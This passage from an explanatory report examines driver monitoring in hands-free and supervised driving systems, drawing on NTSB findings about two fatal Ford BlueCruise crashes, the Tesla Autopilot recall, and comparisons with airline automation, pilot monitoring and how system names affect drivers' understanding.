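| 1.2 s | 40 m | Looks at the screen for 1 s |
| 0.2 s | 7 m | Looks at the road |

The road was straight and lit, and the Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds. When the second alert sounded, an attentive driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked firmly could still have stopped in half the remaining distance. The driver of a car ahead had seen the Honda and changed lanes.

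The alert apparently made the driver look up, since the system stopped warning him, but within three seconds he was looking at the screen again. Each short look at the road reset the timer. Throughout the last five seconds, the system recorded him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. The looks were too short to be much use. NTSB cites laboratory research in which people watched very brief clips of traffic and missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards when only one clip in a hundred contained one.

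NTSB calculates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. The true period must be a little longer, because the look that set off the alert at 29 seconds began at least five seconds earlier. Either way, his behaviour was close to Euro NCAP's limit of ten seconds in 30. That limit might have produced an extra warning in time, depending on his glances between the two alerts, which the car did not record in detail. But none of his last three looks at the road would have been long enough to reset the count.

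The car's cruise control did not brake for the stopped Honda. Ford had designed it not to brake for stationary vehicles above 65 mph, because it might also brake for signs and bridges. (NHTSA gives the threshold as 62 mph.) Emergency braking was on but did not detect a hazard. At that speed, the driver was the only protection against a stopped car, and Ford did not specifically say this in the owner's manual.

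### Philadelphia: eyes towards the windscreen

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit two stationary cars in a motorway work zone in Philadelphia. One had broken down and the other had stopped to help. Both of their drivers died. The Mach-E was travelling at 72 mph where the limit was 45.

The driver had received one alert, 26 seconds before the crash. For the last five seconds, the system recorded with high confidence that she was looking at the windscreen. The car saved a single image, taken two seconds before impact. It showed her upright, with both eyes open, holding a dark object with straight and curved edges near the top of the steering wheel.

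Investigators recreated the driver's position in a similar car and asked a man to look at a phone held in his line of sight to the road. The system classed his gaze as "Front Windshield" every time. When he looked just below the windscreen, it correctly classed his gaze as off the road. The system estimated gaze direction well, but it could not distinguish the phone from the road behind it. Its camera sat on the steering column and pointed at the driver's face, so it could not capture anything between the wheel and the windscreen.

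The NTSB concluded that the driver was probably using a phone and that alcohol had also impaired her, perhaps with cannabis adding to the effect. BlueCruise's camera monitoring was not designed to detect impairment or drowsiness. Ford has a separate feature that checks a driver's steering for signs of drowsiness, but it works only when the driver is steering, so it gives no protection in hands-free mode, when a drowsy driver has least to do.

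Euro NCAP tests whether driver monitoring systems detect phone use at the sides of the steering wheel, just below the view through the windscreen. A camera that passes might still miss a phone held directly in line with the driver's view of the road. Newsday reported that prosecutors had charged the driver with homicide while driving under the influence and that the case had no trial date.

### What the NTSB recommended

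NTSB found that the probable cause in both crashes was the driver's failure to respond, which it linked to over-reliance on the automation. It also found that the monitoring was inadequate and made six new recommendations:

- NHTSA should require every new car with a supervised system to warn about accumulated short glances, to distinguish a look at the road from a look at an object in front of it, and to time its warnings so that looks away stay short.
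- Ford should make the same changes to monitoring in its new vehicles.
- Ford should ensure that emergency braking is on whenever BlueCruise is, and should limit speeding according to the system's abilities and the road. The version in the crashes let drivers switch emergency braking off.
- The Department of Transportation should issue guidelines for supervised systems, covering maximum speeds and designs that keep drivers involved.
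- NHTSA should require cars to notify their makers of reportable crashes.
- NHTSA should require cars to record the system's status, its faults and its alerts to the driver.

NTSB also repeated its call for all new cars to have equipment that detects drunk drivers and prevents or limits their driving. It sent the recommendations to the Transportation Secretary on 14 April 2026.

Ford said it would give NTSB's recommendations "serious consideration" and noted that one of the two drivers was impaired by alcohol, according to Shepardson's Reuters coverage of the hearing. Skores's *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* reports that Ford also stressed investigators had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because the monitoring worked as Ford had designed it and NTSB objects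 to that design. NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the crashes would still have happened with an updated version of BlueCruise.

The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* describes Ford documents from 2018 and 2019 reporting that some test drivers stopped watching the road or failed to respond to warnings to retake control. Ford said it had since improved the graphics and messages, and that its technology is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention. Drivers have now covered a billion hands-free miles with BlueCruise, according to Dnistran in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*, but that figure does not measure how much of the time they were watching the road.

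NHTSA said it would review the recommendations and that it had three BlueCruise investigations pending. NHTSA opened one of them with *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025). It covers about 129,000 Mach-Es and concerns the system's failure to detect stationary vehicles at motorway speeds in the dark, and whether drivers can respond when the system reaches such limits. In July 2025, after SAE International showed little interest in helping, NHTSA had told NTSB that it had enough expertise to write performance standards for driver monitoring by itself. It has since presented research but set no standard.

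### The Autopilot recall

Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 because, according to its filing, Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA had been investigating Autopilot for more than two years. It had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part (NHTSA, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). Tesla delivered the remedy remotely as a free software update.

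NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes:

- an option to switch Autopilot on with one pull of the lever, so that steering against it switches off the cruise control as well
- stricter attention requirements near traffic lights and stop signs away from motorways
- closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on
- a week's suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings
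- larger warnings, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y

In April 2024, four months after the recall, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked. It had learned of 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. In nine, the car hit something in its path; in six, it lost grip; and in five, the driver had accidentally overridden the steering while cruise control stayed on.

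Those 20 crashes do not prove that the remedy failed, since even a good remedy would not prevent every crash. To judge its effect, NHTSA needed to know how far cars had driven with and without the update, so it asked Tesla for weekly mileage. NHTSA's other observations were more informative. The one-pull option was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change the setting while driving. When the cabin camera was obscured, NHTSA's test centre found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began.

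The week-long suspension is the most promising change. It could deter drivers who are not bothered by a chime, whereas drivers in Mueller's study lost Autopilot only until the end of the trip. Tesla presumably has the data to show whether suspended drivers behaved better afterwards, and NHTSA requested the dates of every strike and suspension.

NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion by December 2026. In March 2026, it moved its separate investigation of Full Self-Driving to a more advanced stage and extended it to about 3.2 million vehicles, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*.

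### False alarms

A driver monitoring system with stricter limits catches more lapses in attention but also gives more unnecessary warnings. For example, a camera might assess a driver every ten seconds, or 360 times an hour, and the driver might be distracted in 2% of those periods. If the camera detects 95% of the distracted periods and wrongly flags 2% of the others, it will give about seven correct warnings and seven false ones an hour. About half the warnings from even an accurate camera can therefore be false, because most drivers are attentive most of the time.

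People learn to dismiss a warning that is often wrong. Some warnings are technically correct but useless. For example, BlueCruise treats every zone except the windscreen as a distraction, so it may warn a driver who looks at the mirror and over the shoulder for several seconds while waiting for a gap to change lanes.

Letting drivers look away for only three seconds at a time, instead of five, will catch some legitimate checks of mirrors and junctions. Requiring a longer look at the road before the timer resets should bother attentive drivers much less, since they already look ahead for two seconds at a time. The San Antonio crash is a strong argument for making at least the second change.

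### Drivers whom cameras read badly

A camera may work well on average but poorly for some people. Glasses reflect infrared light, and narrow or drooping eyelids hide part of the pupil. The driver in San Antonio wore glasses, and in the image the car saved, one eye looked closed and the other half open. He may have been blinking, but the image shows how little information the software sometimes receives.

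If the false-alarm rate in the example above were 6% for someone with narrow eyes, that person would get 21 false warnings an hour instead of seven. Where warnings lead to a lockout or a week's suspension, that person could do nothing wrong and still lose a feature they had paid for. Manufacturers therefore need to test on a wide range of faces before they add penalties. IIHS's grades and Euro NCAP's stars do not show buyers how error rates differ between groups of drivers. Publishing those rates would be a reasonable condition for stricter enforcement.

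### Cameras and privacy

A camera that monitors the driver can also record a passenger's face, expressions during a private conversation or a medical emergency. It can give a warning without storing any of this, so EU law requires distraction warning systems to work as a closed loop. They may not record continuously or keep more data than they need, and third parties may not access the data.

In the United States, by contrast, Ford requires drivers to agree to share data before they first use BlueCruise, although owners can opt out later and keep the feature. One programme records the car's location, speed and alerts every second on roads where hands-free driving is available. Another transmits changes in gaze status from a random selection of cars. Consent is less clear when several people share a car. The Philadelphia driver had the same surname and address as the Mach-E's registered owner,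 but may not have been the person who agreed to share data.

Investigators complain that cars keep too little data and that outsiders cannot read it. NTSB needed Ford's help to read the data, and Ford needed a special tool from the camera's supplier. Without that help, neither NTSB nor the police could have established that BlueCruise was on.

A common compromise would be to store gaze zones and warnings but no pictures. In the Philadelphia crash, those records would have indicated that the driver was attentive, because only the image showed the object in her hand. Ford's system saved that one image because of the crash. Keeping a few images after a serious crash, with legal limits on who may see them, would preserve the evidence that mattered most and intrude far less than continuous recording.

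### The lapses that remain

Monitoring works best against long, visible lapses. A camera can detect a driver who has turned to the back seat, is reading something in their lap or has closed their eyes for several seconds. A car that then slows down and stops does not need the driver's cooperation. Sensors in the steering wheel can get drivers to put their hands back on it. Mueller's results suggest that people will comply quickly with whatever the car measures, especially if they would otherwise lose the feature.

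Better software can already reduce the problem of repeated short glances. The phone in Philadelphia is harder to detect, though a second camera with a view of the driver's hands might work. Detecting alcohol may require different sensors.

Gaze cameras cannot detect that a driver is thinking about work, or that a driver watching an obstacle expects the car to deal with it, as some did in Victor's experiment. The NTSB therefore argues for designs that keep the driver involved, such as steering shared between driver and car, and considers them a stronger approach than warnings. BlueCruise allowed drivers to make small steering corrections without switching it off, but in hands-free mode it gave them no reason to make any.

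## How aviation and road rules compare

Airline pilots have supervised automation for much longer than motorists have. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimates that automation is in use for about 90% of flight time. Those who support relying on drivers to supervise automation cite this as proof that people can do it, while critics cite crashes in which pilots failed to. Both sides tend to leave out how much help pilots get from their colleagues, training and cockpit design.

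### Supervising one approach

On an airliner, the pilot flying controls the aircraft's path. The pilot monitoring watches the aircraft and its systems, calls out deviations and intervenes if necessary, according to the FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017). Since 2003, the FAA has preferred "pilot monitoring" to the older term "pilot not flying" because the newer term describes what that pilot does.

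FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) makes clear that the pilot flying the aircraft keeps that role when the autopilot is on. A pilot who needs to do something distracting should first hand control to the other pilot, who accepts it aloud, but a lone driver has nobody to hand control to.

An airliner cruising at 39,000 feet may have to cross a certain point on its route at 16,000 feet, as in a New York arrival that Casner and Schooler (2014) describe in *Thoughts in Flight*. A computer calculates where to start the descent, and the pilots check the answer with a rough calculation of their own. At 2,000 feet a minute, descending 23,000 feet takes 11.5 minutes, in which an aircraft at 300 knots covers about 58 nautical miles. If the pilots expect about 60 miles and the computer gives 20, someone has probably entered a wrong number.

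The pilot flying then selects a mode, a setting that determines how the autopilot carries out the descent. The main display shows which modes are active, and the FAA recommends checking it after every change, because the aircraft may not have entered the mode the pilot wanted. At some airlines, pilots called out every change, but they tended to stop when they got busy. Some airlines therefore ask for callouts only when a change is unexpected or comes at a critical moment.

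Airlines also have to watch for procedures that interfere with pilots' work. One airline required an announcement to passengers as the aircraft passed 10,000 feet, but dropped the requirement because it occupied one pilot just when the crew was likely to receive new altitude instructions and radio frequencies.

Closer to the runway, the pilot monitoring might call "One dot high", meaning the instrument shows the aircraft one mark above the correct path. The pilot flying answers "correcting" and does so. In the FAA's example, if the pilot flying ignores two calls in a row, the pilot monitoring announces "I have control, going around", takes over and climbs away.

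The approach also has to pass a gate, a height at which the crew must abandon the landing if the aircraft is not stable. The Flight Safety Foundation, an independent safety organisation, puts it at 1,000 feet above the airport when pilots must rely on instruments and 500 feet in good visibility. Campbell, Zaal and colleagues, in *Go-Around Criteria Refinement for Transport Category Aircraft*, list typical criteria:

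- The speed is no more than 5 knots below the reference speed or 10 to 20 knots above it.
- The aircraft is descending at no more than 1,000 feet a minute.
- It is within one dot of the correct descent path, and within half a dot to one dot of the runway's centreline.
- The engines are above idle, at a suitable power setting.
- The wheels are down and the flaps are set for landing.

An aircraft approaching at 140 knots on the usual three-degree slope takes about 80 seconds to descend the last 1,000 feet and 40 seconds to descend the last 500. The crew can therefore still climb away safely when it decides whether to land, and does not have to judge whether the landing can be saved.

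In practice, crews abandon only about 3% of unstable approaches. Campbell and colleagues report that pilots consider the criteria too complex or too strict, and that managers may not know how often crews ignore them. In their simulator experiments, landings were about as good when pilots decided at 300 feet rather than 500 whether to continue, but significantly worse when they decided at 100. The researchers propose that pilots be allowed to correct problems at the two higher gates but be required to go around if the aircraft is still unstable at 300 feet. That seems sensible, although pilots in a simulator have no schedule or passengers to consider.

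Campbell and colleagues also repeat an estimate that going around could have prevented 54% of all accidents. That figure is doubtful because it comes from multiplying the 65% of accidents that happen during approach and landing by 83%, which is the avoidable share of runway excursions only.

### Cockpit design and training

Under 14 CFR 25.1302 (eCFR, *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*), an aircraft manufacturer must show that trained crews can safely do everything its cockpit equipment requires of them. The equipment must behave predictably and let pilots intervene. As far as practicable, it must also help them manage the mistakes they can reasonably be expected to make with it. The rule makes exceptions for poor manual flying, recklessness and sabotage.

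A similar rule for cars would require a manufacturer to show that ordinary owners catch a supervised system's errors, including after months of use. RDW has not publicly answered ETSC on this point.

Alerts have their own rule, FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022):

| Alert | What the crew must do | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Notice and respond immediately | Red |
| Caution | Notice immediately, respond afterwards | Amber or yellow |
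| Advisory | Be aware, and perhaps respond later | Any except red or green |

Cockpit warnings and cautions must reach pilots through at least two senses. Manufacturers must design the system to minimise false and unnecessary alerts. If a faulty alert interferes with flying, pilots can turn it off, but the control must not be so easy to reach that they use it by reflex, and the cockpit must clearly show that the alert is off.

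The FAA also advises airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions allow, sometimes for an entire departure or arrival. It opposes both blanket rules, such as never flying manually at night, and monthly quotas that lack scientific support. This guidance is not binding, but separate regulations require airlines to train pilots in manual manoeuvres, including stall recovery and flight with unreliable airspeed readings. Under the standard US rules, a captain needs a proficiency check or simulator training every six months, and a first officer every year.

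Pilots can be checked often and still be poorly prepared. The FAA warns that pilots know many of the exercises so well that the results may not show their underlying skill. It suggests adding surprises, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without the usual guidance. Monitoring also got little attention in training for a long time. When federal auditors reviewed 19 airline simulator training plans for a 2016 report, only five specifically mentioned monitoring.

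### What pilots think about

Casner, a NASA psychologist and qualified airline pilot, and Schooler, a psychologist, asked 18 airline pilots to fly the New York arrival in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. Every two minutes, an experimenter asked each pilot whether they were thinking about the task at hand, something else to do with the flight (such as planning ahead), or something unrelated (such as dinner). Each pilot answered eight times.

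| Situation when asked | Task at hand | Other thoughts about the flight | Unrelated thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using less automation | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| Using more automation | 27% | 56% | 18% |
| Missing an altitude or speed target | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| Meeting the targets | 26% | 53% | 21% |
| Operating the automation's controls | 47% | 51% | 2% |
| Hands off those controls | 24% | 52% | 25% |

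Pilots who used more automation thought ahead more, which is the benefit its supporters promise. Pilots' minds wandered mainly when everything was going well and they had nothing to operate. The level of automation made little difference to mind wandering, but only 24 of the 144 answers came from pilots using less automation, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Pilots also chose the level themselves.

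Casner and Schooler think pilots' minds wander more on real flights, because the simulated arrival was short and busy and the pilots knew someone was evaluating them. In another of their studies, according to UC Santa Barbara, pilots reported unrelated thoughts up to half the time and often missed events as a result.

The researchers conclude that fixing the remaining faults in cockpit automation might make pilots' minds wander more. If the same is true of cars, a supervised system would need a better way to keep its driver involved each time its software improved. One remedy comes from Casner's earlier work, in which pilots who talked briefly about where they were and where they were going regained the awareness they had lost by using advanced navigation equipment.

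### Skills that fade

Casner and other colleagues also tested 16 pilots of 747-400s, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, to see which skills survive years of flying with automation. The pilots' hand-eye skills held up well. They could generally follow a route and fly an approach manually, even though only two said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the display that guides manual flying turned off.

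The pilots' mental skills had declined more. Without the navigation computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. Some misjudged where they were, and others forgot to start a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud. When the researchers secretly caused an altimeter to fail, all the pilots noticed something was wrong, but 12 still strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed indicators failed, 15 of the 16 followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Half of the pilots triggered it at least four times.

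The test was harder than a real flight in that the co-pilot was not allowed to point out problems or suggest solutions. The researchers had also disabled the automatic alerts for these failures. The results show how one pilot copes without the usual backup, so they are more relevant to a lone driver than to an airline crew.

Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, but with 16 pilots the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8, and it doesn't show that wandering caused the errors. Still, Bainbridge's argument that people lose the skills they need to take over appears to hold for the skill of working out what is happening, and less so for the skill of handling the controls.

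*Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG, 2013), a report by a working group of regulators, industry and researchers, made 29 findings and 18 recommendations. It found that pilots often deal with problems before they become dangerous, and that the aviation system relies on this. It also found that pilots sometimes trust automation too much and are reluctant to intervene. The FAA's guidance on manual flying and monitoring is partly a response to the group's work.

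### Air France 447: a sudden handover

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic with 228 people on board. The captain had left two co-pilots in charge while he rested. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft also lost the protections that normally prevent a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to provide enough lift.

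The airspeed readings were wrong for less than a minute. If the crew had kept the nose and engine power roughly where they were, the aircraft would have kept flying safely. Instead, the pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet and stalled. The stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the handover, but none of the three pilots recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

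The crew had about 26 times as long as the ten seconds that UN Regulation 157 normally gives a fallback user. A car at 130 km/h would travel 9.5 km in the time the crew had. The accident shows that extra time helps little if people do not understand why they have control. French investigators found that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly manually at high altitude with unreliable airspeed, and that the cockpit did not clearly show that the speed readings disagreed.

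This is a good reason for a Level 3 car to include the cause in a takeover request. A picture of hands on a steering wheel shows the driver what to do, but "roadworks ahead" or "sensor blocked" would also help them decide where to look. However, a driver usually has an easier problem than the Air France crew, because slowing down gently and staying in the lane is a reasonable first response to many failures.

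### Asiana 214: a mode the crew misunderstood

On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 was approaching San Francisco in clear weather, too high for a normal landing. The pilot flying the aircraft selected "flight level change", a mode that takes it to whatever altitude the crew has set. The crew had already set 3,000 feet in case they needed to abandon the landing, so the aircraft began to climb.

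The pilot switched off the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. As a result, the autothrottle, which controls engine power, changed modes and no longer maintained the speed, but the pilot thought it still did.

At the 500-foot gate the speed was right, but the engines were idling and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute. Either problem should have made the crew go around. They continued, and the speed fell to about 34 knots below the target. They tried to climb away below 100 feet, too late to avoid hitting a sea wall short of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died.

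Three pilots were in the cockpit of the Asiana 777 when it crashed, and the pilot monitoring was an instructor. A training committee that advises the FAA cites this crash and Air France 447 as prime examples of poor monitoring. The NTSB blamed the crew's management of the descent and poor monitoring of airspeed, but it also listed the complexity of the automation as a contributing factor, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had not adequately explained. The FAA had published its rule on predictable cockpit equipment only two months before the crash, and the 777 was designed in the 1990s.

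In some Tesla crashes, cruise control stayed on after the driver accidentally overrode the automated steering, which suggests a similar risk of confusion. If a manufacturer has good reason to keep one function on without the other, the car should make it obvious which one is still active.

### Boeing 737 MAX: a function missing from the manual

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a flight control function called MCAS, which moved the tail to push the nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Boeing intended it for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, but later extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail further.

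In 2016 Boeing asked the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The FAA staff who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know that Boeing had extended MCAS to low speeds. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the change.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in Indonesia. The captain countered it more than 20 times, but it kept activating, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. The pilots could have stopped MCAS with two switches, but they did not know it existed, and several other alerts were distracting them.

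Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly to an unwanted activation within about four seconds. A US House committee later reported that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator as early as 2012. The time drivers need to take over from an automated road vehicle also varies widely.

The second crash shows the limits of disclosure. By the time Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off on 10 March 2019, Boeing had told airlines about MCAS and how to switch it off. The crew used the switches, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail back by hand. They restored the power, MCAS activated again, and all 157 people on board died. Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide. Before it returned to service, Boeing had to make MCAS compare both sensors and limit how often it could activate, and the FAA required simulator training for pilots.

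A 2020 US law requires manufacturers to inform the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path or speed without a command from the crew. Disclosure matters for cars too, because a carmaker can change how a supervised system behaves with an overnight software update. Drivers should know if the car has started to overtake by itself or no longer brakes for something it used to detect, but they do not need to know about every change in the code. The regulator needs more detail, including what happens when one sensor fails.

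### One pilot in the cruise

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has studied what would happen if airlines flew with less backup in the cockpit. Under "extended minimum crew operations", two pilots would handle take-off and landing, but one would rest during the cruise while the other flew alone. EASA also considered flights with only one pilot on board. Airlines could then fly long routes with fewer crew members.

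The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre led the research, which EASA published in June 2025. The research concluded that a level of safety equivalent to normal crews "can currently not be demonstrated", according to African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists pilot incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness and the lack of cross-checking as risks that today's cockpits could not adequately reduce. A resting pilot only partly addresses these risks, since someone who has just woken up needs time to understand the situation. The Air France captain returned quickly but still could not work out what was wrong.

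EASA has paused the idea of single-pilot operations, so two pilots remain the norm on large European airliners. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that EASA will reconsider once manufacturers have developed and tested "smart cockpits", which would have to manage the pilot's workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide automatic backups. Pilots' unions welcomed the decision. Unions have an interest in keeping pilots' jobs and airlines have an interest in cutting them, but the research came from neither group.

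The study does not prove that one pilot is unsafe, and AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025) notes that the study used current cockpit designs as its reference. But EASA requires proof that one pilot is as safe as two before airlines can leave a trained professional alone with the autopilot, even in the quietest part of a flight. Road authorities let an ordinary motorist supervise alone in much denser traffic. A lower standard for cars is partly justified, because an airliner crash can kill hundreds of people and ordinary driving is already far more dangerous than flying. But it would be odd to cite airline practice in support of hands-off driving when that practice includes a second pilot.

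### Airliners and private cars side by side

The table compares US airline flying with private cars that have a supervised system or a fallback user.

| | Airliners | Private cars |
|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | Often minutes in the cruise, seconds near the ground | Often a few seconds; normally at least ten after a Level 3 request under UN rules |
| Training | Training on the aircraft type, then regular checks and simulator sessions | An ordinary driving licence and a manual |
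| Second person | Another qualified pilot with set duties | None |
| Monitoring of the operator | The other pilot, and airlines' reviews of flight data | Hand and gaze sensors, compulsory under UN rules but not in the US |
| Standard displays | Common alert ranks and colours, though mode names differ | Some common warning symbols, but no common display of who is driving |
| Disclosure of design changes | Regulator reviews manuals and training | UN rules require notice of software updates; the US has no general equivalent |
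| Recorders | At least 25 hours of flight data and 2 hours of cockpit sound | Usually seconds of crash data, plus whatever else the maker keeps |
| Confidential reporting | A NASA scheme with some protection from penalties | No equivalent for drivers |
| Independent investigation | Every accident | Selected crashes |

One advantage cars have over airliners is that a driver monitoring system gives feedback within seconds of a lapse in attention. Airliners do not normally have cameras that check whether a pilot is looking at the instruments, and the FAA lists the lack of feedback after a lapse as a barrier to good monitoring. Unlike a colleague, though, a driver monitoring system cannot point out that the car has failed to detect a stopped lorry.

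### Practices that could transfer to cars

A common ranking for alerts would be easy to adopt. If an immediate demand to steer looked, sounded and felt much the same in every car, people who rent or share cars would not have to learn a new signal each time. Road rules should also adopt aviation's duty to minimise unnecessary alerts.

Cars could apply a version of the approach gate before a handover. Besides checking the driver's gaze, the car might return control only if its speed is steady, it is centred in its lane and no vehicle is dangerously close. Otherwise it would make a safe stop, much as Canada and others have proposed for unprepared drivers under UN Regulation 185. The main weakness of the airline version is that pilots ignore the criteria in 97% of unstable approaches. Software would avoid this by applying them every time. But the criteria would have to be few and realistic, or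 cars would often stop unnecessarily.

Cars could use a modified form of the spoken exchange pilots use to hand over control. A car cannot rely on the driver saying "I have control", but it can require a deliberate action and then confirm clearly that the driver is in charge. Brief questions about the road ahead might also keep drivers involved, as conversation did for Casner's pilots. These questions need testing on real roads first, since having to read them on a screen would take drivers' eyes off the road.

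Confidential reporting is harder to adapt for roads. Under the American aviation scheme, pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names. The FAA generally does not penalise an unintentional violation that the pilot reported within ten days, provided it was not a crime or an accident. Pilots know their equipment well and have a professional interest in the results. Many drivers could not say which mode their car was in, so a scheme open to all of them might produce many vague reports. A road scheme could begin with test drivers and remote assistance staff, who are trained and can describe what happened. It would add most by collecting reports of near misses.

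Test drivers could also use the airline model of two people with set duties, as Uber's did until a few months before the Tempe crash. Requiring a second trained person would not work for private motorists, since many drive alone and a passenger may be a child. Simulator checks every six months would be too expensive for millions of owners, but a short practical lesson and occasional practice at taking over might be affordable. The FAA's distrust of quotas suggests that a carmaker should test whether such practice works before making it compulsory.

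### Why airline safety does not settle the argument

Airlines' excellent safety record is evidence that people and automation can work well together, but it results from the whole system, including trained pilots and air traffic controllers. Controllers usually keep airliners miles apart or 1,000 feet apart vertically, whereas cars pass within a metre or two of each other. An autopilot normally follows a planned path through airspace that others have cleared, and does not have to distinguish a plastic bag from a child. The record does not show how safe flying would be with one untrained pilot and no controllers, and EASA was unwilling to remove even one pilot for part of a flight.

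The three accidents do not show that pilot supervision usually fails, because investigators write reports when a crew misses an automation error, not when a pilot notices the wrong mode and corrects it in two seconds. The 2013 working group looked at normal operations as well as accidents, so its finding that pilots frequently prevent trouble deserves as much weight as its finding that they sometimes trust automation too much.

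The accidents also involve different failures. The Asiana crew failed to monitor their airspeed, which is the closest parallel to a driver supervising a Level 2 system. The Air France crew noticed the handover at once but misunderstood the situation, which is more relevant to Level 3. The Lion Air pilots were flying by hand while a function they had not been told about repeatedly pushed the nose down. That crash is a strong argument for disclosure and for not depending on a single sensor, but it provides little evidence about whether people can monitor an autopilot.

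Professional pilots' minds wander when things go well, even with a colleague beside them and an experimenter behind them. This is evidence against the common assumption that careful, motivated people will keep watching because it is their job. A private driver is unlikely to do better over months of uneventful commuting. Carmakers can, however, design a car to stop if its driver does not respond. An airliner over the Atlantic has to keep flying, so its designers have much more reason to keep two people in the cockpit.

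## Whether names, manuals and displays inform drivers

Pilots learn what each autopilot mode does by training on the aircraft they will fly, whereas drivers learn about a supervised system from its name, advertisements, a salesperson, the manual and the car's own screens. Most drivers know that they must keep watching the road, but many are badly wrong about what the system will fail to do.

### What people infer from a name

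In 2018, researchers telephoned 2,005 American drivers and asked what would be safe to do while using a supervised system (Teoh, 2020, *What's in a name?*). Each driver answered questions about two of five system names, chosen at random, so about 800 people judged each name. The researchers did not tell them which carmaker used the name or what the system did.

IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that 48% of respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot". For each of the other names (Super Cruise, Traffic Jam Assist, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPILOT Assist), the share was 33% or less. Six per cent thought it would be fine to nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others.

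The survey had about 800 answers per name, so a gap of 15 percentage points is too large to be due to chance. But few respondents had used such a system, so the survey measured first impressions. It also showed that a name can lead people to underestimate what a system can do. Cadillac designed Super Cruise for hands-free driving, yet at least two-thirds of the people who heard that name did not think it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel.

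In a AAA survey of 1,003 American drivers, 40% expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to be able to drive the car by themselves, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey Finds Names of Automated Driving Systems Causing Confusion*.

*Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (IIHS, 2022) reports a survey of about 600 regular users, roughly 200 for each of three systems.

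| System | Users comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving | Hands-free by design |
|---|---|---|
| Cadillac Super Cruise | 53% | Yes |
| Tesla Autopilot | 42% | No |
| Nissan/Infiniti ProPILOT Assist | 12% | No |

Super Cruise came out worst, although its name had seemed fairly harmless in the earlier survey. Cadillac had advertised it with drivers patting their laps and clapping along to a song, and owners could let go of the wheel every day. The advertising and the hands-free driving probably shaped owners' beliefs more than the name did. The systems' users also differed in age and sex. Most Super Cruise users were over 50, and most Super Cruise and Autopilot users were men, while ProPILOT users included about as many women as men. The survey therefore can't show how much of the difference came from the name, the advertising, the design or the buyers.

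### One car under two names

An experiment can separate these causes better. For *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), Singer and Jenness taught 90 people to use Super Cruise in the same Cadillac, with its logos covered. They told half that the system was called "DriveAssist" and stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. They told the other half that it was called "AutonoDrive" and stressed what it could do and how much work it would save.

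Both versions were accurate and included the important safety information, but they differed in emphasis. In the DriveAssist video, the driver rested her hands in her lap near the wheel. In the AutonoDrive video, she put them behind her head and smiled, and the narrator, enthusiastic until then, read the limitations quickly in a flat voice. Within each half of the participants, a third read a printed guide, a third watched the video and a third rode along for a demonstration.

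Before anyone drove, 88 of the 90 correctly answered that they could let go of the wheel but had to watch the road and be ready to take over at all times. The two groups nevertheless had different ideas of what the car would do:

- The AutonoDrive group was more confident that the car would avoid a collision in all eight situations the researchers described, including a deer walking towards the lane.
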